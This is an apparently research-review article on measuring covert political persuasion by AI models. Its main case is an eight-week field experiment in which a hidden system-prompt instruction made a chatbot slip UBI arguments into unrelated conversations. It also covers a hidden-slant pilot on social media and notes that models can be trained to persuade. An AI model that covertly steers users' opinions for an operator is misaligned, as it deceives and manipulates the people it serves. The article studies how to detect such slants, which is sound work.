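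Another possible cause of the asymmetry is that people who choose a chronological feed react differently to an algorithm. The researchers randomized the feed people used during the study, but not the one they had chosen before it. Reweighting the two groups to match on age, education and other measured traits changed the results little, but other traits, such as a desire for control, could still matter. A cleaner design would randomly switch the algorithm on for some chronological users and, seven weeks later, randomly switch it off again for half of them. This would measure the effects of switching it on and off in the same kind of people.

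For an assistant, the arithmetic of removal shows why the starting point matters. Suppose slanted answers have already moved users by $E$ points, and further slanted answers only keep them there. The operator now removes the slant for a random half. If a share $f$ of the shift fades during the test, then

$$\text{effect of removal} = -E \times f$$

With $E = -4$ and $f = 0.1$, removing the slant raises ratings by only 0.4 points, a tenth of the original effect. If nothing fades, the result is zero however much the assistant changed people's minds. Because a removal test measures how quickly people forget, an investigator who reads it as a measure of persuasion will underestimate how much the assistant persuaded people.

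The same problem affects features already in wide use. ITIF's *How Personalization Drives Consumer Choice and Autonomy* notes that OpenAI expanded ChatGPT's memory of past conversations in 2025 and that Google added memory tools to Gemini in 2026. An operator that turned memory off for some existing users today would be running a removal test. It could better learn what memory adds by withholding the feature from a random share of new users at sign-up.

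### Meta's 2020 election experiments

Academics and Meta ran a series of large experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election, several of which removed something users already had. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one. People spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but the researchers detected no effect on their political attitudes. Andrew Guess discusses two companion experiments in the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*. One reduced posts from like-minded sources and the other removed reshared posts, and neither changed attitudes.

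Gauthier and colleagues also found no effect when they switched an algorithm off, and their study changes how these results can be interpreted. Meta's users had spent years with the algorithm before it was switched off, and they kept the friends and pages it had helped them find. The 2020 results can't show how the algorithm affected people when they first encountered it. They also can't show that it had any effect, because an algorithm with no political effect would have produced the same null results.

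The advertising experiment was the most precise of these tests. In *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026), Meta replaced political ads with other ads in the feeds of randomly chosen participants for the last six weeks of the campaign. The samples contained 36,906 Facebook users, of whom 27,608 completed the final survey, and 25,925 Instagram users, of whom 19,483 completed it. Participants knew the researchers might change their feeds, but not that the change would involve ads. The average Facebook user in the control group saw 23 political ads a week.

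The researchers found no significant effects after correcting for the number of outcomes they tested. Their intervals exclude effects larger than 0.043 SD on political knowledge, polarization, participation and the perceived legitimacy of the election, and larger than 0.024 SD on opinions of Trump. The limit for opinions of Trump is a fifth of the shift that Gauthier and colleagues found when people switched X's algorithm on.

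This is good evidence that political ads did little in those six weeks. The control group kept seeing new ads, so the experiment tested more than whether people forget old ones. But it began late in a heavily covered campaign, and Allcott and colleagues say that ads might matter more earlier. Few of the ads were also suited to changing minds. Among the presidential ads that Facebook's control group saw, 46% asked for donations and only 26% tried to persuade, and most went to the party's own supporters. A slanted assistant would also answer people who disagree with it or have no opinion yet.

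An effect too small to detect may still be worth paying for. Allcott and colleagues calculate that they can rule out a gain of more than 30 net votes per $1,000 of presidential advertising, but an earlier study of television ads found a gain of only about six. Adding a line to a system prompt costs an operator almost nothing, so even a tiny effect on each user could make it worthwhile.

Deactivation experiments cut off access to the whole platform, including the accounts people follow. PsyPost's *Did access to Facebook help Trump in the 2020 election* describes one in which 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users left their platform for one or six weeks. According to *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (2024), leaving Facebook may have reduced net votes for Trump, though the estimate missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. Gauthier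 and colleagues think this result fits their explanation, because people who leave a platform stop seeing the accounts it led them to, but such an uncertain estimate is only weak support.

### Five days with a personalized chatbot

Google DeepMind ran a controlled test of chatbot memory, although it was much shorter than a holdout and did not measure political beliefs. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), people discussed personal relationships with a language model for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. The model remembered nothing between sessions for one group, received summaries of the earlier conversations for another, and received a profile based on a long questionnaire for a third. The analysis covers the 992 people who completed all five sessions and passed at least one attention check.

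People felt closer to the chatbot each day and rated it as more competent and useful, but these ratings rose about equally in all three groups. The researchers attribute the rise to repeated exposure. That is plausible, but no group answered the daily surveys without talking to a chatbot, so random assignment doesn't support this conclusion as it does the comparisons between groups. Answering the same questions every day might also have changed people's ratings.

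Memory did seem to make some difference. People whose chatbot remembered them revealed more about themselves as the days went on. In a final task, they also accepted somewhat more of the AI's plausible suggestions than the control group did (0.17 SD), but not significantly more of its impossible ones. The results on disclosure and plausible suggestions come from exploratory analyses with no correction for multiple testing, so they still need to be confirmed.

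On the first day, before the chatbot had anything to remember, people in the memory group were 0.35 SD less inclined to take its advice than the control group. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the system prompt, which told the model in both personalized groups how to tailor its replies. A holdout meant to isolate memory should therefore keep the rest of the prompt identical across groups.

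The study was also too small to find effects like those on X. The researchers designed it to detect differences of 0.30 SD between groups, two and a half times the shift caused by switching on X's algorithm. Five days of use also gives a chatbot much less to store in memory than a year of daily use.

### What goes wrong in long experiments

The longer an experiment runs, the more people leave it, and they may leave one group faster than the other. In Facebook's holdout, 3.1% of users without ads who saw the survey invitation completed the survey, compared with 2.4% of users with ads. Brynjolfsson and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for nonresponse and got the same result with or without the weights. They also found little sign that ads had caused people to leave Facebook.

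Such reassurance may not be enough when the shift in beliefs is small. A stricter check is to discard answers from the group with the higher response rate until the rates match, once by removing the highest answers and once by removing the lowest. Statisticians call the two estimates *Lee bounds*. With Facebook's response rates, this would discard 23% of one group's answers. If the answers followed a bell curve, that would move the group's average by 0.39 SD in either direction, over three times the effect measured on X. In the X experiment, 22.7% of the people who had to switch feeds dropped out, against 20.9% of those who didn't, so the same calculation discards about 2% of the answers and moves the average by less than 0.06 SD. Gauthier and colleagues computed Lee bounds from their actual data and concluded that dropout does not explain their results.

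The operator can also end the comparison early. Allcott and colleagues planned to keep removing political ads into December, but Meta unexpectedly stopped serving political ads to everyone at the election, so the two groups no longer differed. When a holdout group stays on an old AI model, the model's knowledge goes out of date and newer models can do more, so people in the group may start to use the assistant less or switch to a competitor. A difference in beliefs could then reflect how much people used the assistant rather than how it answered. To avoid this, an operator can give everyone the current model and withhold only one feature. It can also start a new holdout every few months, although each group will then show only a few months of accumulated change.

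Holdout users keep hearing a slanted assistant's arguments from friends, colleagues and newspapers, so leaks between the groups also grow with time and shrink the measured gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues similarly note that their result shows what happens when one user stops seeing ads, and that prices, products and the site's content would also change if Facebook removed ads for everyone. Randomizing whole towns would capture some of the effect of people talking to one another, but it would leave even fewer independent units than randomizing households.

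Finally, like a short test, a holdout can't detect any slant that the original version shares with its successors. Investigators could add a group that stops using the assistant, as in the deactivation experiments. But these people would look for answers elsewhere, and a search engine or another company's chatbot may have its own slant on rent control.

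## An eight-week field test of covert persuasion

Velez and colleagues tested whether small amounts of persuasion add up over two months of ordinary use. Between August 5 and September 28, 2026, a chatbot worked arguments about a universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone with no conditions attached, into conversations on other subjects. Eight weeks of these conversations moved opinion about a tenth as far as one openly persuasive chat did.

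### Building an assistant and hiding an argument in it

The researchers built their own assistant, with web search, voice and a phone app. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2 by default and offered Claude Sonnet 5 as an option. They emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 people enrolled.

The researchers asked participants who already used AI to have their usual assistant write a "handoff document" describing the user's preferences. The new assistant then followed this document so that it would be more like the one they knew. The researchers also paid participants to spend four weeks on tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims. Average trust in the assistant rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

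The researchers then sorted 3,160 active participants into 158 blocks of 20 people with similar views on UBI, usage habits and trust in the assistant. Within each block, they randomly assigned nine people to the covert version (1,422 in total), seven to an unmodified assistant (1,106), and four to the unmodified assistant plus one overt chat about UBI at the end (632). Randomizing within blocks prevents chance from putting many more UBI supporters in one group than in another.

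The covert version differed by one instruction in the system prompt, which assigned the model the side opposite to the user's own. For the 99 people in this group who had no view, the researchers chose the side at random. The instruction also told the model to watch for talk of jobs, money, taxes, automation, poverty or welfare. If an opening arose naturally, the model was to explain UBI and add a sentence or two of argument, at most once per conversation. Otherwise it was not to bring up UBI.

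They picked UBI because few Americans have firm opinions about it and because it fits into everyday talk about work and money. AI developers also have a plausible motive to promote it, as a response to jobs lost to AI.

The instruction had two matching versions, one for UBI and one against, and the researchers struggled to get the model to raise the topic equally often under both. In tests of a first draft, the model raised UBI in 8 of 40 conversations when told to argue for it and in 2 of 40 when told to argue against it. After automated revision of the wording, the rates in 100 new test conversations were 30% and 23%. The gap widened again in live use. A week into the experiment, 29% of the users assigned arguments for UBI had encountered the topic, compared with 16% of those assigned arguments against it.

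The final survey asked participants, on five-point scales, whether the government should provide a UBI, whether it should pay every adult citizen about $1,500 a month, and whether every citizen should be guaranteed enough to live on. The researchers standardized the three answers and averaged them into an index, in which a positive number means movement toward the side argued.

A total of 2,566 people answered, 81% of each group. Everyone then had a short chat inside the survey and answered the three questions again. In the overt group, a chatbot argued against each person's view of UBI, while the others chatted about autumn. The overt and control groups had been treated the same until that chat, so the researchers pooled them to estimate the covert effect.

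### The covert effect and the overt effect

| Comparison | People | Effect toward the side argued | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion vs. none | 2,566 | 0.034 SD | −0.000 to 0.069 |
| One overt chat vs. none | 1,406 | 0.36 SD | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| One overt chat vs. eight weeks of covert persuasion | 1,658 | 0.31 SD | 0.24 to 0.37 |

The covert effect has a standard error of 0.018 SD and a p-value of 0.025. That p-value comes from a preregistered one-sided test, which counts only movement in the predicted direction as evidence. A two-sided test would give about 0.05, the usual threshold, and the experiment was too small to detect an effect of this size reliably. It is therefore uncertain whether the covert version had any effect. The upper end of the interval is more informative, because it implies that the average effect is unlikely to exceed 0.07 SD, a fifth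 of the overt effect.

Velez and colleagues also treated the $1,500 question as a hypothetical ballot measure. In that vote, the covert version shifted the result by 1 percentage point toward the side it argued for (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7), and the overt chat shifted it by 21 points.

Signing the index mattered here, as it does in a test for pandering. People who had opposed UBI moved 0.057 SD toward it, and people who had supported it moved 0.022 SD away. Supporters were the larger group, so a plain average of everyone's opinion would have changed by less than 0.01 SD.

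Responses to the one UBI question in the weekly surveys gave no sign of an effect building up gradually. The difference was not significant in any of the seven surveys taken during the treatment, and the estimates ranged from −0.020 to 0.023 SD. However, most people in the covert group had not yet encountered the topic when the earlier surveys went out.

### Few openings, and little effect from each

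Chen and colleagues describe persuasion as two steps, receiving a message and accepting it, and the covert version did poorly at both. The covert group had 92,308 conversations, about 65 per person. The assistant mentioned UBI in 3.4% of them, or roughly two per person.

The researchers had expected almost everyone in the group to encounter the topic, but after five weeks only a third had. They then made two changes for participants in every group. On September 9 they put an economics story at the top of the assistant's daily news digest, and on September 16 they added suggested questions about economic and financial subjects to the home page. Even so, only 60% of the covert group had encountered the topic by the end. Velez and colleagues estimate that reaching that share without the changes would have taken 11 more weeks.

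The assistant did not always argue its assigned side when the topic came up, because the model sometimes hedged. When it was supposed to oppose UBI, it often began by acknowledging the policy's benefits. Among people who answered the final survey, assignment to the covert version raised by 51 percentage points the share who ever saw the assistant argue its assigned side.

That figure makes it possible to estimate the *complier effect*, the effect on people who met the argument because of their assignment. If everyone else was unaffected, the intent-to-treat effect is an average over 51% who moved and 49% who did not:

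$$0.034 = 0.51 \times \text{complier effect} + 0.49 \times 0$$

$$\text{complier effect} = \frac{0.034}{0.51} \approx 0.067 \text{ SD}$$

Velez and colleagues report 0.068 from unrounded figures, with an interval of 0.000 to 0.136. The exposed users averaged nearly three such conversations each, so this is the effect of several mentions.

The division depends on two assumptions besides random assignment. One, called *monotonicity*, is that nobody would have encountered the argument only if assigned to the unmodified assistant. This is safe here because fewer than 1% of the people with the unmodified assistant ever saw it argue the relevant side. The other, the *exclusion restriction*, is that the covert version changed opinions only through conversations in which it argued its assigned side. This is less certain, and 0.067 is too high if hedged mentions also moved people in the intended direction,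 or too low if they reminded supporters of what they liked about UBI.

The calculation also splits the tenfold gap between the covert and overt effects into two parts. Only about half the group encountered the argument, which accounts for a factor of two. The remaining factor of five must come from the exposed users, who moved by 0.07 SD, compared with 0.36 SD for people in the overt chat.

Weak models do not explain the field experiment's result. In a separate survey experiment with 1,000 people, a single persuasive conversation about UBI moved opinion by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek and 0.82 SD with Claude. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, also found Claude models the most persuasive of the seven models they tested. However, only 28% of participants in the eight-week field experiment ever chose Claude during the treatment.

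Length is a better candidate explanation. The sentences naming UBI totaled a median of 54 words per covert conversation and 212 per overt one. Users who ask about a household budget may also skim past a remark about national policy.

Timing also contributes to the difference, since the researchers measured the overt effect within minutes and the covert effect up to eight weeks after a mention. About a quarter of respondents had given the assistant an opportunity to persuade them in the 24 hours before the final survey. Among them, the complier effect was 0.14 SD, twice the overall figure. This comparison is not randomized, and Velez and colleagues warn against interpreting it causally.

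### A hidden slant on a topic people were paid to discuss

A pilot during the practice weeks helps separate the effects of secrecy from those of brevity. In late July, the researchers randomly assigned all 4,423 enrolled participants to one of two hidden instructions for the assistant about social media and mental health, and paid them to discuss social media with it. One instruction was to make the best case for social media's benefits, volunteer none of the harms and steer web searches toward favorable evidence. The other was to give both sides.

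The slanted version moved an index of five opinions 0.17 SD (SE 0.04) in favor of social media, compared with the balanced version. Neither version disclosed its instructions, so an assistant can be persuasive even when its aim is hidden. The main difference from the UBI test is that these conversations were about the slanted topic.

The researchers removed both instructions on July 29 and kept asking the questions. The effect was 0.10 SD three weeks after the first measurement, then stayed between 0.06 and 0.08 SD for several more weeks. By the final survey it had fallen to 0.03 SD and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The researchers had not preregistered the pilot, and each of these estimates has a standard error of about 0.04, so the exact path of the decline is uncertain.

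Even a rough estimate of how the effect fades helps interpret the UBI result. Nearly half of the users exposed to the UBI topic first encountered it in the last three weeks, and in the pilot about three fifths of the effect remained after three weeks. If mentions of UBI had started out as strong as the overt chat and faded at the same rate, the exposed users should still have been around 0.2 SD from where they began. They were only 0.07 SD away, so the mentions were probably weak from the start.

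### Whether more openings meant more persuasion

Velez and colleagues also tested whether people whose conversations gave the assistant more chances to bring up UBI changed their views more. To keep the comparison based on random assignment, they reran each person's conversations from the practice weeks with the covert instruction and recorded how often the model brought up UBI. This rate predicted later exposure, as people in the top third went on to average 1.87 persuasive conversations and those in the bottom third 0.78.

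The third of participants with the highest predicted exposure were no more persuaded. The covert effect changed by −0.003 SD for each standard deviation increase in predicted exposure, with an interval of −0.045 to 0.038. Velez and colleagues take this as a sign that the message had little effect even on those who received it.

However, the test only weakly supports that. The covert group averaged 1.2 persuasive conversations and moved 0.034 SD, or about 0.03 SD per conversation. If each conversation added that much, the top third would have moved about 0.03 SD further than the bottom third. The two groups' predicted exposure probably differs by about two standard deviations, so the expected change is only about 0.015 SD per standard deviation of predicted exposure, which is well inside the interval. The data fit a steady gain from every extra conversation about as well as they fit no gain.

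### What users noticed

The covert persuasion was slightly noticeable. Compared with people on the unmodified assistant, users of the covert version agreed more that the assistant was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 SD) and that it felt biased (0.12 SD). They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it (0.11 SD each). All four differences are barely statistically significant after correcting for the number of questions asked. The overt chat was far more noticeable, with a difference of 1.55 SD on whether the assistant was trying to persuade.

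The covert version appeared to change people's view of the assistant more than their view of UBI. But every weekly survey had asked participants about UBI, which gave them a reason to pay attention when the assistant mentioned it. Ordinary users would have no such cue and might notice less.

Velez and colleagues argue that covert persuasion has a commercial cost for companies because suspicious users can leave. The evidence is mixed. Willingness to continue using the assistant dropped in the covert group, but people in that group trusted it about as much as the others did and sent about as many messages. However, they were paid $4 for each week with at least ten conversations, and might have used the assistant less without the payments.

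Users would probably like overt persuasion less than covert persuasion. The researchers took 437 conversations in which the assistant had covertly brought up UBI, generated a new reply to each opening message under the overt instruction, and scored both replies with a model trained to predict user preferences. The covert replies scored 0.41 SD higher.

### How far the result carries

No one seems to have published a response to the experiment in the ten days after its release on November 25. Several writers had expected a similar result. Simon (2026) argued in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that winning people's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening. Linch (2026) thought in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that AIs' advantage over professionals probably did not extend outside the lab.

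Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, based the case on the 2026 midterm elections, in which one campaign's text-message chatbots got a reply from only 1.7% of the voters they targeted. Campaign chatbots have to interrupt strangers, whereas users in the field experiment talked to the assistant about 65 times each. Even so, too few of those conversations were on the relevant subject.

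Several features of the experiment probably made persuasion easier than it would be for a company. One was the topic, which users discussed relatively often. Economic problems featured in 1.8% of conversations on the platform and everyday money and work in another 4.5%, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion. The news story and suggested questions raised exposure further, but every group got them, so the comparison between groups is still fair.

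Other features of the study worked against persuasion. Participants had used the assistant for only four weeks, and they had consented to a study that might show them persuasive information, which may have made them wary. They were also more likely to vote than registered voters in general, and Velez and colleagues note that politically engaged people tend to be the hardest to persuade.

Paying participants could have either increased or reduced persuasion. It led some people to have more conversations than they otherwise would have, which created more opportunities to persuade them. But it may also have led to perfunctory conversations, in which a participant who needed a tenth conversation by the end of the week asked something trivial and gave the answer little attention.

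The researchers had planned a second survey four weeks after the first, but canceled it because the covert effect was so small. That was reasonable for the covert group, whose effect had little room to fade, but the survey would also have shown how long the overt effect lasted. The tenfold ratio compares a covert effect that was days or weeks old with an overt effect that was only minutes old, so the ratio could be much smaller a month later.

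The experiment also tested only one kind of covert persuasion, in which the assistant has to find a way to bring up its subject. The line about rent control would instead apply when users had already asked about rents, and it would shape the whole answer. The social-media pilot, which found an effect of 0.17 SD, is a closer guide to that case, although an operator cannot pay its users to ask. An operator could also favor one political side across many subjects, which would give it far more chances to persuade but leave more evidence for anyone checking the answers.

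An assistant has the most opportunities to express a lean when that lean concerns the task itself. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal inference analyze data with an AI agent. For each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favor, and the specialists did not know this. They chose the agent's favored option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Some may have gone along without being convinced, and choosing a statistical method is different from forming a political belief. Still, every participant encountered the agent's lean, because the work required them to make these decisions.

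Finally, the covert instruction was deliberately mild, and the researchers changed only the prompt. A company can also train the model to persuade. Simon describes a study by the UK's AI Security Institute and others, with more than 42,000 participants, in which such training increased persuasiveness more than using a larger model did. This training could make each mention of UBI more persuasive, but the assistant could still mention it only when someone brought up money or work.

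## How many people it takes to detect a very small shift

Velez and colleagues estimated that eight weeks of covert persuasion had an effect of 0.034 SD, which they could barely distinguish from zero with 2,566 respondents. The number of people needed to detect an effect is proportional to the inverse square of its size, so detecting an effect a tenth as large takes a hundred times as many people.

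### The formula for two equal groups

Suppose investigators put $n$ users in each of two arms and measure attitudes in standard deviations. The standard error of the difference between the arms is then

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

By the usual two-sided standard, a difference is statistically significant if it lies more than 1.96 SEs from zero. If the true effect were exactly 1.96 SEs, half of all such tests would miss it, because sampling error lowers an estimate as often as it raises one. *Statistical power* is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size if it exists, so this test would have a power of 50%. Investigators usually want 80%. In a bell curve, 80% of values lie above the point that is 0.84 SEs below the center, so the true effect $d$ has to be 0.84 SEs beyond the threshold:

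$$d = (1.96 + 0.84)\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

When opinion on a yes-no question is about evenly split, the standard deviation (SD) is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} = 0.5$, or 50 percentage points. A shift of one percentage point is therefore 0.02 SD.

| True effect | In SD | Users needed per arm |
|---|---|---|
| One overt chat about a universal basic income (UBI) | 0.36 | 120 |
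| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 | 13,600 |
| One percentage point on an evenly split question | 0.02 | 39,000 |
| A tenth of a percentage point | 0.002 | 3.9 million |

The top row shows why a few hundred people can be enough for survey experiments on AI persuasion. Almost no one except the companies that run the assistants could run a test as large as the bottom row requires. Even a shift of a tenth of a percentage point among 100 million users is a net change of 100,000 people.

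Investigators can sometimes increase the size of the effect instead of the sample. With mirror-image instructions, the gap between the two arms may be twice the gap between either arm and a neutral version, in which case the test needs a quarter as many people.

### A 61-million-person experiment with a small control group

Facebook ran one of the largest tests of a small political effect on the day of the 2010 US congressional elections. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) reports that 60 million adult users saw a reminder to vote with the faces of friends who had reported voting. Another 611,044 users saw the reminder without the faces, and 613,096 saw nothing. The researchers matched 6.3 million users to public voting records. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw the reminder with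 faces than among those who saw nothing (SE 0.17). The researchers estimate that the reminder with faces added about 60,000 votes among recipients and 280,000 more among their close friends. They suggest that earlier studies may have found no effect of online messages because conventional samples were too small.

Even this experiment was less sensitive than its size suggests. The *minimum detectable effect* is the smallest true effect that a design would detect with a chosen power. At 80% power it is 2.8 SEs, which here is 0.48 points, more than the effect the researchers found. The reason is the size of the control group. When the arms differ in size, the standard error is

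$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_2}}$$

and the smaller arm contributes most of it. The control group held 1% of the users, so it probably held only about 63,000 of the 6.3 million matched ones. An even split of the same people would have cut the standard error to roughly 0.03 points and the minimum detectable effect to about a tenth of a point.

Facebook repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election. *Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) reports that Facebook kept the control group small so that most users would have the same Election Day experience. The study compared 14.5 million people with a control group of 150,139, which is about as precise as comparing two groups of 297,000 each.

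The same arithmetic applies to a holdout group. The holdout needs at least half the number in the table, or 6,800 people to detect 0.034 SD, no matter how many users are on the current version of an assistant. For a company with hundreds of millions of users, a holdout of 0.5% is more than enough, provided the people in it answer a survey.

### Why advertisers with millions of users still could not tell

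In *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, Lewis and Rao (2013) analyzed 25 experiments in which large American retailers and financial firms spent $2.8 million on online ads. The median campaign reached more than a million people. In a typical one, the ads had to raise sales by 35 cents per person to make a healthy profit, but sales per person had a standard deviation of $75, so the effect to detect was only 0.0047 standard deviations. An experiment with 2 million people would detect an effect of that size about 95% of the time on a one-sided test, while one with 200,000 would detect it about a quarter of the time.

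Most of the experiments were too imprecise to answer the advertisers' questions. Nine of the 25 had less than a 50% chance of detecting any effect from a campaign that just broke even. Only three could reliably distinguish a 50% return from no return. The published version, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015), reports that the median confidence interval for the return on investment was over 100 percentage points wide.

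Attitudes are in some ways easier to measure than sales. Most people buy nothing from a given store in a given fortnight and a few spend hundreds of dollars, whereas answers on a five-point scale can differ by at most four points. Lewis, Rao and Reiley, in *Measuring the Effects of Advertising*, also point out that counting sales over a longer period adds noise faster than it adds effect. A survey in the eighth week avoids this accumulation because it records an attitude at one moment. But retailers could look up what millions of people had bought, and no comparable record of opinions exists.

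An operator also cannot make up for weak experiments by comparing users in its logs who encountered a slanted answer with users who did not. Lewis and Rao give the example of an ad that pays for itself if it converts one viewer in 6,000. If the ad goes to people who were already 10% more likely to buy, the resulting gap between viewers and others is about 600 times the effect of the ad. People who ask an assistant about rents surely differ from other users in their views on rent control by more than a few thousandths of a standard deviation.

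Pooling many experiments helps. Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer (2017), in *The Online Display Ad Effectiveness Funnel & Carryover*, combined 432 experiments on Google's ad network, averaging 4 million users each, and found clear effects, with a median rise of 17% in visits to advertisers' sites. An assistant's operator could pool tests of many updates to learn how much a typical update shifts opinion, although the average could hide the effect of a single slanted update.

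### Dilution

Users who never encounter the slanted answers make a persuasion test much harder. If a share $p$ of users encounter them and each of these users moves by $e$, the average effect is $p \times e$, and the number of users needed per arm is

$$n = \frac{15.7}{(p \times e)^2}$$

Velez and colleagues estimated that people who encountered the covert argument because of their assignment moved by 0.068 SD. If only 5% of users encounter such an argument, the average effect is $0.05 \times 0.068 = 0.0034$ SD, and the test needs about 1.4 million people per arm to detect it.

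An exposure rate of 5% or lower is plausible. Abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations on the researchers' platform. At that rate, fewer than 3% of users with 65 conversations each would have raised it, even if no one raised it in more than one conversation. Velez and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that requests for a voting recommendation made up about 0.01% of US conversations with its assistant Claude in the last week of September 2026.

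Besides shrinking the average, the other 95% of users add noise to the comparison, because their attitudes will differ a little between the two arms by chance even though they do not respond to the variant. If the investigators could exclude these users from both arms, they would need only $15.7/0.068^2 \approx 3,400$ exposed users per arm. At an exposure rate of 5%, that means recruiting 68,000 users per arm, a twentieth of the 1.4 million needed when everyone is included. *Zero to Hero* (Deng, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) gives the same figure for online experiments in general: when a change reaches 5% of users, excluding the rest cuts the variance roughly twentyfold.

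Investigators can see from the logs who in the slanted arm got a slanted answer. It is harder to find the comparable people in the control arm, because nobody there got one and the investigators have to work out who would have, had they been in the slanted arm.

### Ghost ads and ghost answers

Advertisers used to solve this problem by showing the control group an ad for a charity and comparing the people who saw it with the people who saw the real ad. That stopped working when platforms began to show each ad to the people most likely to click on it. Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer (2016), in *Ghost Ads*, imagine a maker of luxury shoes whose control group sees ads for a sea turtle rescue. The software soon starts showing the two ads to different kinds of people, so comparing their viewers becomes meaningless.

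Their solution is to simulate the auction that decides which ad a user will see. For a control user, the platform runs the auction as if the shoe ad were competing, records whether it would have won (this record is called a *ghost ad*), and then shows the user some other ad. In the version that Google adopted, the platform runs the simulation for users in both arms before the real auction, and analysts compare only the users for whom the ad wins the simulation. Johnson and colleagues tried this on a sporting-goods retailer's campaign. The simulation identified 566,377 such users, and 99.9% of those in the treatment group saw the ad. The variance was 5.9 to 16.4 times lower than in a comparison of all users in the experiment, depending on the outcome measured.

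An assistant could keep a similar log of ghost answers. Whenever a user in either arm sends a message, the software would generate the slanted variant's reply without showing it, check whether it contains the slant, and record the result. It would then send the reply from the user's assigned arm. Generating a hidden reply to every message takes a lot of compute, so an operator might use a small classifier that flags questions about rents.

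When Velez and colleagues replayed conversations from the practice weeks, they could predict only roughly who would encounter the argument later. Replaying the messages people send during a test would show more exactly who encounters it.

The method requires that assignment not affect who gets flagged. *Network experimentation at scale* (2020) formally assumes this, and also assumes that assignment has no effect on people without a flag. Therefore, only a user's first flag is safe to use, just as only opening questions are safe to compare across arms. Johnson and colleagues found that the first flagged ad was similar in both arms but later ones differed, partly because people who had bought something stopped getting the ads.

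Analyzing only people who logged in can bias the comparison, as the 2012 Facebook experiment shows. The 2010 analysis had covered only people who logged in on Election Day. In 2012, Facebook also sent some of the treatment group a phone notification, which caused some people to log in. Among those who logged in, the treatment and control groups differed in age. Jones and colleagues therefore analyzed all 15 million matched users, a third of whom had not logged in that day, and accepted a noisier estimate.

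The assumption about unflagged users fails if the classifier misses some slanted answers. For example, it might flag every question about rents but miss questions about homelessness, where the line about rent control also changes the reply. The assumption also fails if flagged users pass the arguments on to others.

Investigators also have to use the simulation to flag users in both arms, then compare the flagged groups. Suppose they instead compare treated users who actually got a slanted answer with control users who would have got one according to the simulation. If the simulation flags 10% too many people, they would be comparing 1,000 treated users with 1,100 control users, and the extra 100 may differ from the rest in ways that affect the result.

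A correct comparison estimates the effect on flagged users, and *Navigating the Evaluation Funnel to Optimize Iteration Speed for Recommender Systems* (2024) warns that this changes how to interpret the estimate. Multiplying it by the share of users with a flag gives the average effect over all users. Deng and colleagues propose an estimator for cases where only the treatment arm has flags, and in their tests it could be as precise as one that uses flags from both arms.

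The eight-week experiment gives some idea of the gain. Velez and colleagues used classifiers to flag messages that could have led the covert assistant to bring up UBI. During the treatment, participants in both groups averaged about 18 conversations with such a message, so there was no sign that group assignment affected the flagging.

| Respondents with an opening | People | Effect (SD) | SE | Effect divided by SE |
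|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the day of the final survey | 289 | 0.122 | 0.055 | 2.2 |
| Within seven days before it | 1,834 | 0.059 | 0.021 | 2.8 |
| All respondents | 2,566 | 0.034 | 0.018 | 1.9 |

Leaving out people with no opening in the last seven days made the effect clearer. Keeping only those with an opening on the same day doubled the estimate again but left too few people. The researchers chose these windows after the fact, so the table is better evidence of the trade-off than of the effect's size.

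### Earlier answers as a source of precision

Most of the variation in what people think of rent control was there before the test began. If investigators ask beforehand, they can compare each person's final answer with the answer they would have predicted, and only the unpredicted part counts as noise. Let $R^2$ be the share of the variation in final answers that earlier answers predict. The number needed becomes

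$$n = \frac{15.7}{d^2}\,(1 - R^2)$$

An $R^2$ of 0.5 halves the required sample, and an $R^2$ of 0.8 cuts it to a fifth. For an effect of 0.034 SD, an $R^2$ of 0.8 reduces the sample from 13,600 people per arm to about 2,700.

The eight-week experiment came close to the latter figure. With groups of 1,154 and 1,412 respondents, an unadjusted comparison would have had a standard error of about 0.040 SD. Velez and colleagues reduced it to 0.018 by adjusting for six earlier measures of each person's views on UBI, among other things. An $R^2$ of about 0.8 would be expected to give that reduction, as would a sample nearly five times as large. Their social media pilot had more respondents (2,922) but no such adjustment, and its standard error was 0.038.

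Once a test adjusts for people's earlier attitudes, other information about them adds little precision. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had ChatGPT argue with 2,144 Americans about economic beliefs, including the benefits of rent control, and adjusted for how strongly each person had held the belief. They had planned to adjust for more variables, selected by an algorithm, but dropped them because they improved precision only marginally. Asking the same attitude question several times before the test is probably a better use of the survey, since one answer on a five-point scale measures a person's attitude imprecisely.

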